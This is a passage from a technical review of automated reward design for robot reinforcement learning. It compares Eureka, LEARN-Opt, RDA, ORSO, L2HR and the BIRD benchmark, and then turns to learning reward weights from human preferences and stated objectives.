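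The source code shown to the language model can omit a quantity that the task score uses. Cardenoso and Caarls found this for two walking robots in a later release of Eureka. Someone would have to read both that code and the code that computes the score to notice the omission. Ma and colleagues say that a list of the available quantities can replace the source code, but someone still has to prepare the list.

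Each of a task's five searches took less than a day on a machine with eight A100s, which are powerful AI processors. The searches were this fast because the simulator ran many copies of the robot at once, which can make training up to a thousand times faster. With a simulator a thousand times slower, a one-day search would take almost three years.

### Deriving the task score from a description

Cardenoso and Caarls built LEARN-Opt, which needs neither a task score nor source code. The user describes the system to be controlled, listing what the learner can observe and do, and states the objective in a sentence.

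As in Eureka, a language model writes reward programs and the system trains a policy on each. Another part of LEARN-Opt works out how to judge the results:

1. A language model considers what good behaviour would look like and proposes something to measure.
2. It turns this into a program that calculates the measurement from the recorded trajectories, and a second program that ranks the candidates.
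3. It repeats the process to create three such judges.
4. Each judge picks its favourite candidate, and the majority decides.

Without a task score, a single badly chosen measurement could lead the system to improve the wrong thing throughout the search. Using several judges protects against this.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt ten times on each of five simulated robot tasks, using a small, cheap language model. They then trained policies on each final reward from four new random starting points to check whether the reward was reliable. The table compares these policies with ones trained on the reward supplied with the simulator.

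| Task and measure | Supplied reward | Average of ten LEARN-Opt runs | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hovering: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot: speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Cabinet: share of time open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

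The average run was worse than the supplied reward on all five tasks, but the best run was better on four, though only slightly for hovering. Eureka's average run in this experiment was also worse than the supplied reward on every task. Ma and colleagues' own results came from the best of five searches, so they give little idea of what a user could expect from running Eureka once.

Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the system several times and take the best result. But they identified the best of the ten runs using task scores they had written themselves. A user without a task score would have to compare ten trained policies in some other way, perhaps by watching them.

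LEARN-Opt's search also went better when Cardenoso and Caarls gave it ready-made scores of their own. The four-legged robot's average speed, measured under the conditions of the search, rose from 6.27 to 8.12, and the results varied much less from run to run.

Cardenoso and Caarls adapted the written descriptions from technical documentation and added information from the simulator's source code, so these didn't come from ordinary users either. A building manager could probably describe a heating system in similar detail, but the study didn't test whether practitioners can write descriptions that work.

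### Judging the behaviour from video

A correct task score may not reflect how a robot achieves its goal, as with the humanoid that threw its package. For this reason, Lee and colleagues' system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), uses a vision-language model to observe the trained policies.

RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks. The package instruction had seven, including placing both hands on the back of the box and pushing it forward. The model writes reward programs with a component for each subtask, and RDA trains a policy on each program and records several videos. For every video, the model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains its judgement. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score. The model then uses a summary of the failures to revise the subtasks and the reward.

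In one round, the humanoid moved the box by leaning its chest against it. The model gave the hand-placement subtask 0.5 and noted that the hands were barely touching the box. It changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and it changed the reward so that

$$\text{reward for moving the box} = \text{forward progress} \times \min(\text{left-hand contact}, \text{right-hand contact})$$

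If either hand loses contact, the minimum is zero and pushing the box earns nothing. Adding a bonus for hand contact would have been weaker, because the robot could have given up the bonus and still earned the reward for progress.

After the first rounds of the search, the humanoid delivered the package reliably, but its behaviour was rated only 0.30 out of 1 for how well it matched the instruction. By the end, the rating had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Success alone would have given no reason to continue the search after those early rounds.

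Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's average rating was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47. The gap was smaller on 12 simpler tabletop tasks, where RDA averaged 0.95 and Eureka 0.87. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA's success rate was lower than Eureka's on some tasks. The ratings came from a language model, GPT-4.1, rather than from people. RDA's judge was GPT-5, from the same company, so the two models may well make some of the same mistakes.

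A practitioner using RDA doesn't need a task score, but the simulator has to produce video in which good and bad behaviour look different. Video can show how well a robot carries a box, but it would not show that the rooms on the north side of an office are two degrees too cold. RDA also has to train a policy for every candidate, and its results depend on having several. On two test tasks, the success rate was 20% with one candidate per round and 100% with eight.

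### Spending less on training

Eureka trains every candidate for the same length of time, including those that are clearly failing. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice among candidates as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", to play. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but playing them all equally wastes money on bad ones.

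ORSO keeps a separate, partly trained policy for each candidate reward. At each turn it picks one reward, trains its policy a little further and measures the task score. Suppose there are 16 candidates and enough computing time to fully train only five. ORSO divides each full training run into about 100 slices, which gives it about 500 in total. It could train every candidate for ten slices and still have about 340 left, enough for more than three full runs on the most promising ones.

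Early results can be misleading because one reward may produce quick progress that soon levels off, while another starts slowly and ends up ahead. Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing the next candidate. The best rule tracks each candidate's *regret*, here the total amount by which its policy has fallen short of the best achievable task score. It stops training a weak candidate once its regret matches that of the best one so far, so poor rewards get less training time. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this rule can lose, but the proof assumes that one candidate has the highest total score at every stage, so it doesn't cover a reward that starts slowly and overtakes the others later.

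ORSO was tested on six simulated robot tasks, with a language model writing the rewards. With the largest budget, equal to 15 full training runs, its policies scored 56% higher on average than those from the simpler method of training every candidate to the end. On one processor, ORSO matched the human-written rewards about as quickly as the simpler method did on up to eight. Even very simple selection rules gave much of the benefit.

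This could let a practitioner use a single desktop computer instead of a cluster. However, ORSO measures the task score after every slice of training, so it depends on that score at least as much as Eureka does. Zhang and colleagues call this dependence a key limitation and give the example of a robot that should walk with a "nice" gait.

### Instructions about how to do a task

Practitioners often care about the order in which things happen, or want a rule to apply only during part of a task. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called L2HR for such instructions. In one of the paper's simulations, a rescue robot delivers food and medical supplies. The user wants it to finish delivering one type before starting on the other, and to avoid dangerous areas while carrying something.

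An ordinary reward function sees only the current state and action. If the state doesn't include what the robot delivered last, the reward can't favour delivering the same type again. L2HR solves this by using two policies. A high-level policy chooses the next subtask, such as "pick up food", and a low-level policy carries it out step by step. Each has its own reward:

$$r_{\text{high}} = r_{\text{task}} + \tilde r_H(o^-, s, o) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{low}} = r_{\text{subtask}} + \tilde r_L(s, o, a)$$

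Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *o* the current subtask and *o*<sup>−</sup> the previous one. The language model writes the two terms marked with a tilde. The high-level term depends on the previous subtask, so it can reward a second food delivery after the first. The low-level term depends on the current subtask, so it can penalise dangerous areas only while the robot is carrying supplies. The other two terms, which reward finishing the task and each subtask, must already exist.

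Qian and colleagues prove that two-level rewards can express instructions that a single reward cannot. A programmer could avoid the limitation by adding the last delivery to the state, but a practitioner would have to realise this was necessary. Two-level rewards also helped in a cooking task where a single reward was sufficient in principle. The user wanted the ingredients chopped in a particular order. Among policies that finished the task, 93% of those trained on two-level rewards followed the order perfectly, compared with 10% of those trained on single rewards. The language model could refer to a subtask called "chop onion" much more easily than it could work out from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion.

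L2HR's language model writes eight candidate rewards for each level and does not revise them. The system discards candidates that contain errors or whose policies fail to complete the task, but it does not check whether the remaining policies follow the user's instructions.

To check this, Qian and colleagues recruited 30 non-experts online, 15 for each of two simulations. Participants watched videos without knowing which method had produced them and rated how well the behaviour matched the instructions on a scale from 1 to 5.

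| Instruction | Single reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue: all instructions together | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Cooking: chop in the given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Ratings for avoiding dangerous areas were similar for both methods, as expected, because the state already includes whether the robot is carrying something. These ratings are better evidence than a language model's opinion. But the participants did not write instructions, so the study doesn't show whether non-experts can use L2HR. A user would have to separate wishes about the order of subtasks from wishes about how to do them, and someone would have to supply the list of subtasks.

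### What each method needs from its user

The later methods each remove or reduce some of Eureka's requirements, but several add new ones.

| Method | Environment code | Task score | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Yes, or a list of quantities | Yes | A training run for every candidate |
| Text2Reward | Yes | No | A person to watch and comment after training |
| LEARN-Opt | No, a detailed written description | No | Several complete searches and a way to choose among the results |
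| RDA | Yes | No | Videos that show whether the behaviour is right |
| ORSO | Yes | Yes, throughout training | Less computing than Eureka |
| L2HR | Excerpts | No | Existing rewards for the task and subtasks, a list of subtasks, and instructions sorted into two levels |

All six methods test a reward by training a policy on it, which in practice requires a simulator. Robotics laboratories usually have one, but a hospital that wants a policy for treating patients may not, and it can't try out eight candidate rewards on its patients.

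## How well automated reward search works: the BIRD benchmark

Developers usually choose their own tasks, language models and training budgets when they test a reward-writing system, so their results don't show which system works best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), software that runs 14 published methods through one adjustable loop. Methods that share a step use the same code for it. For instance, Eureka and RDA collect different feedback but rank their candidates with the same code, so differences in their results can't come from how they break ties.

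### Five stages and two kinds of feedback

The loop has five stages:

1. A language model writes candidate rewards from a task description and information about the environment. BIRD hides the reference reward from it.
2. The system discards candidates that are not worth training on. All methods check for coding errors. One method, CARD, also checks whether a candidate gives recorded successes a higher return than recorded failures.
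3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each remaining candidate, either from scratch or starting from an earlier policy.
4. The system evaluates each policy, using a task score, a model's opinion of a video or a person's comments.
5. The system decides which candidates to revise next. Eureka keeps only the best one, while other methods keep a larger group.

*Supervised* methods use the task score during the search, and *unsupervised* methods don't. Eureka is supervised. RDA, which uses a model's ratings of videos, and Text2Reward, which uses a person's comments, are unsupervised. A building manager who can't combine bills and complaints into one score can use only an unsupervised method. Of BIRD's 14 methods, nine are supervised and three are unsupervised. The other two don't feed training results back into the search.

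### Six methods on 21 tasks

The researchers compared six of the methods on simulated robot tasks from four suites.

| Suite | Tasks | What the robot does | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 | An arm presses buttons, opens drawers and moves objects | Share of attempts that succeed |
| MuJoCo | 5 | Simple bodies run, hop, swim, balance or reach | Distance covered, time balanced or distance from a target |
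| Assistax | 4 | An arm helps a patient, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch | Share of time the tool is on target with suitable contact force |
| HumanoidBench | 2 | A humanoid walks or crawls | Forward speed |

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight candidates, except for CARD, which writes one candidate per round and trained only four policies.

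REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. None of the other methods was consistently better than another by more than the margin of error. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than the researchers expected given that it had a tenth of the training.

*REvolve* (2024), by Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, keeps a population of reward programs, which a language model alters and combines. In the original design, people compare videos of the trained policies, and the system turns their preferences into scores. BIRD tested an automated version in which the benchmark supplies the scores, so REvolve's good result supports its search method but not its use of human feedback.

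The supervised methods also had help that most practitioners would lack. On three of the four suites, they ranked candidates by how much the trained policy earned under the expert-written reference reward. These rankings guided the search, although the language model never saw the reward's formula.

RDA had no such help, and its results on Assistax and HumanoidBench were uneven. The researchers suspect that some tasks are hard to judge by eye. A video clearly shows whether a robot has pressed a button, but not whether it has washed a patient properly.

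### Thirty design choices

The researchers next tested 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own. They switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, and ran the result five times on each of nine tasks. Only four choices clearly helped:

- judging each policy as it was at the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward, since further training can make a policy worse
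- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search
- ranking candidates by task success.

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would have looked clearly helpful by chance, so the four are unlikely to all be due to chance. The last of the four requires a task score, so a user without one can use only the other three.

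Some choices showed no clear benefit, including giving the language model the environment's source code, advice on reward engineering, and feedback on each reward component. Ma and colleagues had found that component feedback helped Eureka. Both findings may be right, because BIRD used a much newer language model and different tasks. With only nine tasks, the test could also have missed a small benefit.

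### Whether elaborate search pays

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Eureka wastes information by building only on the best reward from each round. The system keeps a tree of every reward it has tried, with each branch a chain of revisions. When choosing a branch to extend, it favours those that have scored well and those it has rarely tried. The language model then writes eight new rewards. It makes some by changing the weights or by adding and removing components, and others by borrowing parts from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree. At least one has to be quite different.

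Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven tasks, giving each system 80 candidate rewards per task. The table shows average scores on a scale where 1 matches the human-written reward and 0 matches training on the task score alone. One task, opening a cabinet, distorts the averages because the human-written reward did so badly on it that small differences become very large on this scale. The last two columns leave this task out.

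| Language model | Eureka, all tasks | RF-Agent, all tasks | Eureka, without cabinet | RF-Agent, without cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.34 |

Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent's lead shrinks from 0.42 with the weaker language model to 0.15 with the stronger one. In BIRD's comparison, which used a much stronger model than either, RF-Agent had no consistent lead over Eureka. A clever search seems to help most when the language model is weak.

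BIRD's comparison put RF-Agent at a disadvantage, though, because it allowed five rounds instead of the original 11, which left less time for the search tree to grow. In Gao and colleagues' own test on ten difficult two-handed tasks, with 512 candidates each, RF-Agent did much better than Eureka and REvolve. That test used only the weaker language model, and each task took about 40 hours on four graphics cards. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reduce the number of training runs.

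The evidence is better for one part of such systems, the memory of earlier attempts. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) also store past experiments in a tree, together with a model's comments on videos of each policy. They tested the system on three unusual gaits, such as making a four-legged robot walk sideways like a crab. With the full system, the robots' movements matched the requested gait 51% of the time on average. Removing access to past experiments lowered this to 11%, and removing the video comments as well lowered it to 2%. These figures come from repeated trials of one selected policy per gait, not from repeated searches, so luck in the search may account for part of the difference. But the result fits BIRD's finding that a short history helps, and keeping a history requires no extra training.

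### The ERA recipes

The BIRD researchers then looked for a better method by trial and error. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the existing methods had not mastered. They called the result ERA-U. It adds five things to RDA:

- The language model describes its design idea before writing the code.
- The system judges each policy at its best point in training.
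- The judge scores each policy twice on a continuous scale.
- The judge sees numbers from the simulator as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better.

ERA-U's task success was 0.21 higher than RDA's on the four tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. The configuration it was developed from was only 0.01 ahead of RDA. ERA-U added the best-point rule, stopped ending training runs early, and raised the number of runs per search to 40, from the 24 to 30 that most earlier configurations used to save time. These changes were made together, so it is difficult to tell which was responsible for the improvement.

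Several promising ideas failed. One was to check that each candidate reward gave an expert's demonstration a higher return than random behaviour. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, so the researchers dropped it.

The researchers made a supervised version, ERA-S, by changing one setting so that the search ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of the judge's rating, with no further tuning. In a ranking that pooled all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. The order held when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA, but ERA-U's lead over REvolve was too small to treat as a real difference. On the 20 tasks that were hard enough to separate the methods, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, and older methods had the highest on seven.

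ERA-U is the more interesting of the two for practitioners because it did about as well as the best older supervised method without needing a task score from the user. But the researchers used task scores to choose among the 24 configurations, which took roughly 10,000 training runs.

### Smaller gains from later rounds

In all of these methods, the gains shrink as the search goes on. The researchers say this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums of a few terms, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

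They also asked how best to divide a fixed number of candidates between rounds. With Eureka and 16 candidates, the division made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, so feedback helps when the first attempts don't solve the problem. With 80 candidates, starting with large rounds and ending with small ones did about as well as the reverse.

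Later rounds also don't bring the rewards closer to the expert's. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward, ignoring differences in shaping that don't affect the best policy. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD started about 0.2 from the reference and moved slightly further away. The distance also barely predicted how well the trained policy would score, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a good reward can be quite different from an expert's.

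### High scores and intended behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers checked whether high scores meant good behaviour by rating 257 short videos of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot had completed the task and, except on MuJoCo, how natural its behaviour was, meaning how close it came to what they expected. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores for the same videos, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings and the scores rank the videos in the same order.

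| Suite | Correlation | 95% interval | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, people's scores were higher than the benchmark's because the arm seemed to be in the right place, and the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the patient. The raters were probably wrong here. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's scores were higher because they reward staying upright and moving forward, and the raters didn't count much of what they saw as walking or crawling.

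Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand to check whether training was the cause. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. The fault is therefore in the reference reward, which an expert wrote.

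In Assistax's scratching task, one policy also earned at least 75% of the reference reward. At one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they didn't prevent this.

The researchers admit that the study is small, but argue that this matters less for a negative result, since most people would agree that the behaviour was unnatural. They are right about the extreme cases, which more raters would not change. The force on the arm is a measurement, and one policy that earns a walking reward by rocking in place is enough to prove that the reward can be hacked.

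The study can't show how common such failures are. Of the 75 videos with high completion ratings, 11 (15%) had very low naturalness ratings, but the researchers had picked the videos to cover a range of scores, and both raters knew the study's purpose. The raters agreed well about completion (correlation 0.83) but only moderately about naturalness (0.54, from 17 videos that both had rated). No carers or patients took part. They might not mind an odd-looking movement but would probably have strong views about force.

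Replacing the human raters with a model doesn't solve the problem. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. An unsupervised search relies on such ratings, so its guidance gets worse as its policies improve. The model also scored videos in which the camera angle hid the outcome, a problem that people noticed. Similarly, Sadikoglu and colleagues found that a panel of three models gave one robot's trot 3.94 out of 5, although its score from measured movements was 0%.

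### Rewards that look sensible and fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted how often rewards generated by Eureka and URDP fail on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. In URDP, a language model chooses the reward terms and a numerical search tunes their weights.

| Failure | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| The policy learns almost nothing | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| The policy earns a high reward but fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

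For example, one reward for lifting a pot included the pot's upward speed. The policy learned nothing because speed, though seemingly relevant, fluctuates too much from moment to moment. A reward for opening scissors gave the policy points at every step for keeping them open, so the policy held them slightly open and collected the points, much like the agent that stood at the water drinking.

These percentages cover all the rewards the systems generated, not just the ones they chose. Both failures produce a low task score, so a search supervised by that score can discard those rewards. Without a task score, the second failure is harder to catch because the policy's return looks excellent.

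Yang and colleagues' remedy is to work out beforehand which reward terms affect success. They took 140 rewards from 14 training tasks and trained a policy on each with 30 different sets of weights, for a total of 4,200 training runs. They used a statistical model to turn the results into a graph of which quantities influence which others and, ultimately, the task score. They refined this graph with step-by-step records of the robots' movements. When a language model writes a reward for a new task, it receives the graph and must give a weight of zero to any term with no path to the score.

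On six new tasks, the language model wrote 16 rewards in a single round. The average success rate was 85% when it used the graph from the experiments, and 9% when it had to guess the graph from the task description and its general knowledge of hands and pots.

The 4,200 runs took about 50 hours on eight powerful processors. Eureka needed four rounds of revision on each new task, at about an hour per round, so the graph saves time overall only after about a dozen tasks. It is useful for a robotics laboratory with many similar tasks, but not for a building manager with one heating system. The graph also covers only quantities that appeared in the training tasks, so it can't help with a task that involves liquids, for example.

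### Fields with slow simulators or none

All of this evidence comes from robotics, where simulators are fast. One Meta-World search in BIRD took about five hours on eight processor cores. Suppose an office building's simulator needs ten seconds to compute one day, and the heating controller needs 10,000 simulated days of practice. One training run then takes 28 hours, and a search with 40 runs takes 46 days on one machine, or about six days on eight. The manager might perhaps have time for one such search, but not for the ten that Cardenoso and Caarls ran to find a good result, and certainly not for the 10,000 runs behind ERA-U. Where simulators are slow, people would have to adopt a recipe from robotics and hope that it works there.

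The language models may also have had an advantage on these benchmarks because the tasks are public, so their training data could have included some solutions. Gao and colleagues partly tested this by inventing two tasks for a four-legged robot: lying on its back, and running to a checkpoint and returning. The robot succeeded 64% and 52% of the time when trained with Eureka's rewards, 73% and 82% with RF-Agent's, and 12% and 5% with the task score alone. So language models can write rewards for new tasks, at least for a familiar robot.

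Without a simulator, the loop stops at its third stage, but the system can still check candidates against past records, as CARD does. Yang and colleagues did this on a real robot. For each of three tasks, people steered the robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts. The researchers then compared the average reward of every success with that of every failure. Rewards written with the graph scored the success higher in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without it. Chance would give 50%.

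A hospital could run this kind of check on old patient records without changing anyone's treatment. But a reward that passes may still train a bad policy. The BIRD researchers dropped a check of this type. Every candidate, good or bad, had passed it, because almost any sensible reward scores expert behaviour above random behaviour. A stricter check would use trajectories closer in quality, such as two reasonable treatment plans for the same patient, and a clinician would have to decide which is better.

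## Building a reward from stated objectives and comparisons

A program can work out a reward from enough preference labels, such as a clinician's judgements that one treatment plan is better than another. The same labels can also be used to check a finished reward.

### From preference labels to a reward

Most methods of this kind rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the model gives each possible answer a probability. If *A* and *B* are two trajectories and *G* is a trajectory's return, then

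$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

The probability of preferring one plan over another depends only on the difference between their returns. Of the building manager's two heating plans, plan A costs 10 euros and leaves nobody cold, and plan B costs 4 euros and causes 5 degree-hours of cold. If the weight *w* on discomfort is 1.5, the returns are −10 and −11.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the manager prefers A is 82%. At *w* = 1.2 the plans tie and the probability is 50%, and at *w* = 2 it is 98%.

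A program learns the reward by finding the weight that makes the manager's answers most probable. Suppose the manager prefers A to B, but then prefers C to A, where plan C has a cost of 4 euros and 3 degree-hours of cold. A weight of 1 gives this pair of answers a probability of 26%, a weight of 2 gives it 49%, and the best fit, a weight of about 1.6, gives it 68%. When nobody knows which terms belong in the reward, the same procedure can train a neural network as the reward function.

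### Where the model goes wrong

The Bradley–Terry model, as reward learning uses it, assumes that people compare trajectories by adding up the rewards in each. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also consider where a trajectory is heading. This matters because many methods show people short clips instead of complete runs.

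One of their examples compares two clips of a fast-moving car. The first ends when the car is about to hit a brick wall. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip because it contains no penalty yet.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret instead of its return. When nothing happens by chance,

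$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where *V* is the highest return available from a given point onwards. Say a crash costs 100 and a scrape costs 1. The first car could have driven on safely for a return of 0 but now faces −100, so its regret is 100. The second car could not have avoided the scrape, so its regret is 0. A clip of the office between three and five in the morning raises the same problem, because heating costs money then and the benefit comes only when people arrive at nine.

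To test this, the researchers taught people from Mechanical Turk a delivery game, including what each event was worth in dollars, and asked them to compare pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The regret model gave the actual answers an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for guessing. The gap is small, but it affected what a program could learn. Both models led to good delivery policies when trained on hundreds of answers, but the regret model did so more often with smaller sets.

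Under the usual model, adding the same number to the reward for every step also doesn't change any predicted answer when the two clips are the same length, because both returns change equally. But it can reverse the task, because a vehicle that loses a point per step hurries to its destination, while one that gains a point per step avoids arriving.

If two runs start in the same state, continue to the end of the task and involve no randomness, the two models make identical predictions. Showing the building manager whole days instead of short clips would therefore avoid much of the problem.

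Longer trajectories don't help with every inconsistency. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of returns can reproduce all three answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning for language models, attributes such cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons. The review adds that when a program pools answers from people who disagree, pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal what the different groups want. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that uneven attention can make the fitted reward reverse the ranking people would give after careful thought. This might happen if a manager always noticed the bill but only sometimes checked the temperatures.

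A program can fit the model to such answers anyway. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that with enough data the fit settles on the closest match the model allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which questions people are asked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people can also bring their answers closer to the model a program assumes, although changing the wording of the question had a significant effect only in some settings.

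### Asking why each objective matters

Someone must choose the terms of a reward function before comparisons can set their weights. Shi and Knox include this earlier step in a process meant for non-experts, which turns a plain description of a task into a complete reward function. Their running example is planning a car trip.

The user first lists every objective that comes to mind, then keeps asking why each one matters until the answers are things that matter in themselves. Shi and Knox take this idea from Ralph Keeney's 1992 book on decision-making. For example, someone who wants to avoid traffic usually wants to save time. A car rewarded for avoiding traffic rather than saving time could take a long detour even when the busy road was faster.

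The user then finds something measurable for each fundamental objective:

| First objectives | Fundamental objective | Measurable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid roadworks | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Less cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Less passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

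Shi and Knox suggest that the user split an objective into more concrete ones if nothing measurable captures it. If an outcome cannot be observed during training, the user can measure one of its causes instead. If a policy could score well on one measure without achieving the objective, the user can add other measures, so that the easiest way to do well on all of them is to do what the user wants.

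Choosing the measures still takes judgement. Peak acceleration, for instance, is a questionable stand-in for collisions because braking hard to avoid a pedestrian also scores badly.

### Dropping redundant outcomes

A long list of outcomes makes a reward expensive to measure and may count the same thing twice. To shorten it, the user draws a graph with an arrow from each outcome to those it affects, gives each outcome a measurement cost, and marks the ones the reward must account for. The reward accounts for an outcome if it includes that outcome or accounts for all of its direct causes.

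Suppose the traveller cares about trip duration and passenger satisfaction, and draws this graph, with costs in brackets:

```
traffic (4) ----+
                +--> trip duration (1) --+
roadworks (4) --+                        +--> passenger satisfaction (10)
                     jerk (2) -----------+
```

Satisfaction is expensive to measure because someone has to survey the passengers. The traveller needs the cheapest set of outcomes that blocks every route from the starting causes (traffic, roadworks and jerk) to the two marked outcomes. That set is trip duration and jerk, which together cost 3 to measure. Measuring the three starting causes would cost 10, and measuring duration and satisfaction would cost 11.

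Computer scientists call this a *minimum cut*. It is the same problem as finding the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that, when closed, stops water flowing through a network. Standard algorithms solve it quickly even for large graphs.

The answer depends on the accuracy of the graph. If passengers also care about the temperature in the car but the graph has no arrow from temperature to satisfaction, dropping satisfaction removes temperature from the reward without anyone noticing. Shi and Knox assume that experts, or possibly software, can supply the causes. That is plausible for a car trip, but in medicine, working out the causes is often the hardest part of the research.

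### Narrowing the weights

The last step uses comparisons to set the weights. Shi and Knox treat every answer as certain, unlike the Bradley–Terry model, and discard any weights that contradict an answer. The program constructs the trajectories it asks about, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method does, so it can choose the most informative question each time.

With two weights, one for time and one for cost, only their ratio affects which trip is better. That ratio is the number of dollars the traveller would pay to save a minute. A pair of weights is a direction between two axes, at an angle from 0° (only cost matters) to 90° (only time matters), and each question cuts the remaining range of angles in half:

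1. Would you pay 10 dollars more for a trip that is 10 minutes shorter? The traveller says no, so a minute is worth less than 1 dollar.
2. Would you pay 4.10 dollars more? Yes, so a minute is worth at least 41 cents.
3. Would you pay 6.70 dollars more? No, so a minute is worth less than 67 cents.

```
                       Value of a minute, in dollars
              0           0.41  0.67  1.00            no limit
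At the start  |===============================================|
After 1: no   |=======================|.......................|
After 2: yes  |...........|===========|.......................|
After 3: no   |...........|=====|.....|.......................|
              0°          22.5° 33.8° 45°                   90°
```

Three answers have reduced the range to between roughly 25 and 40 dollars an hour. With more weights, the remaining possibilities form a solid region instead of a line, and each answer removes part of it. The program chooses each question so that the cut passes through a central point of the region, and either answer removes a large share.

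The number of questions grows at most in proportion to

$$n \log \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{nR}{\varepsilon}$$

where *n* is the number of weights, *R* is the size of the region at the start and ε is the error the user will accept. With four weights, a starting size of 1 and an error of 0.01, *n* log κ is about 35 (using logarithms to base 2). A tenfold smaller error adds about 13. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so these figures show how the number grows, not how many questions a traveller would actually have to answer.

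### What the process assumes

The process assumes that the reward is a weighted sum. If arriving 20 minutes late is more than twice as bad as arriving 10 minutes late, someone has to think of squaring the lateness, just as discomfort is squared in the heating reward.

It also assumes that people never answer wrongly. The program never asks a question whose answer follows from earlier answers, so the answers can't conflict and the program can't detect a mistake. Suppose a minute is really worth 50 cents to the traveller, who misreads the first question and says yes. The program then offers to save time only at more than 1 dollar a minute. The traveller keeps refusing, and the estimate approaches 1 dollar, twice the true value.

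Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true reward in a similar method. They instead collect answers in batches and allow for some errors. If up to 20% of answers may be wrong, a batch of ten rules out only the rewards that contradict more than two of the answers. Each batch therefore rules out fewer rewards than it would if every answer were trusted. In simulated robot tasks, this method did much better than an existing one when many answers were wrong.

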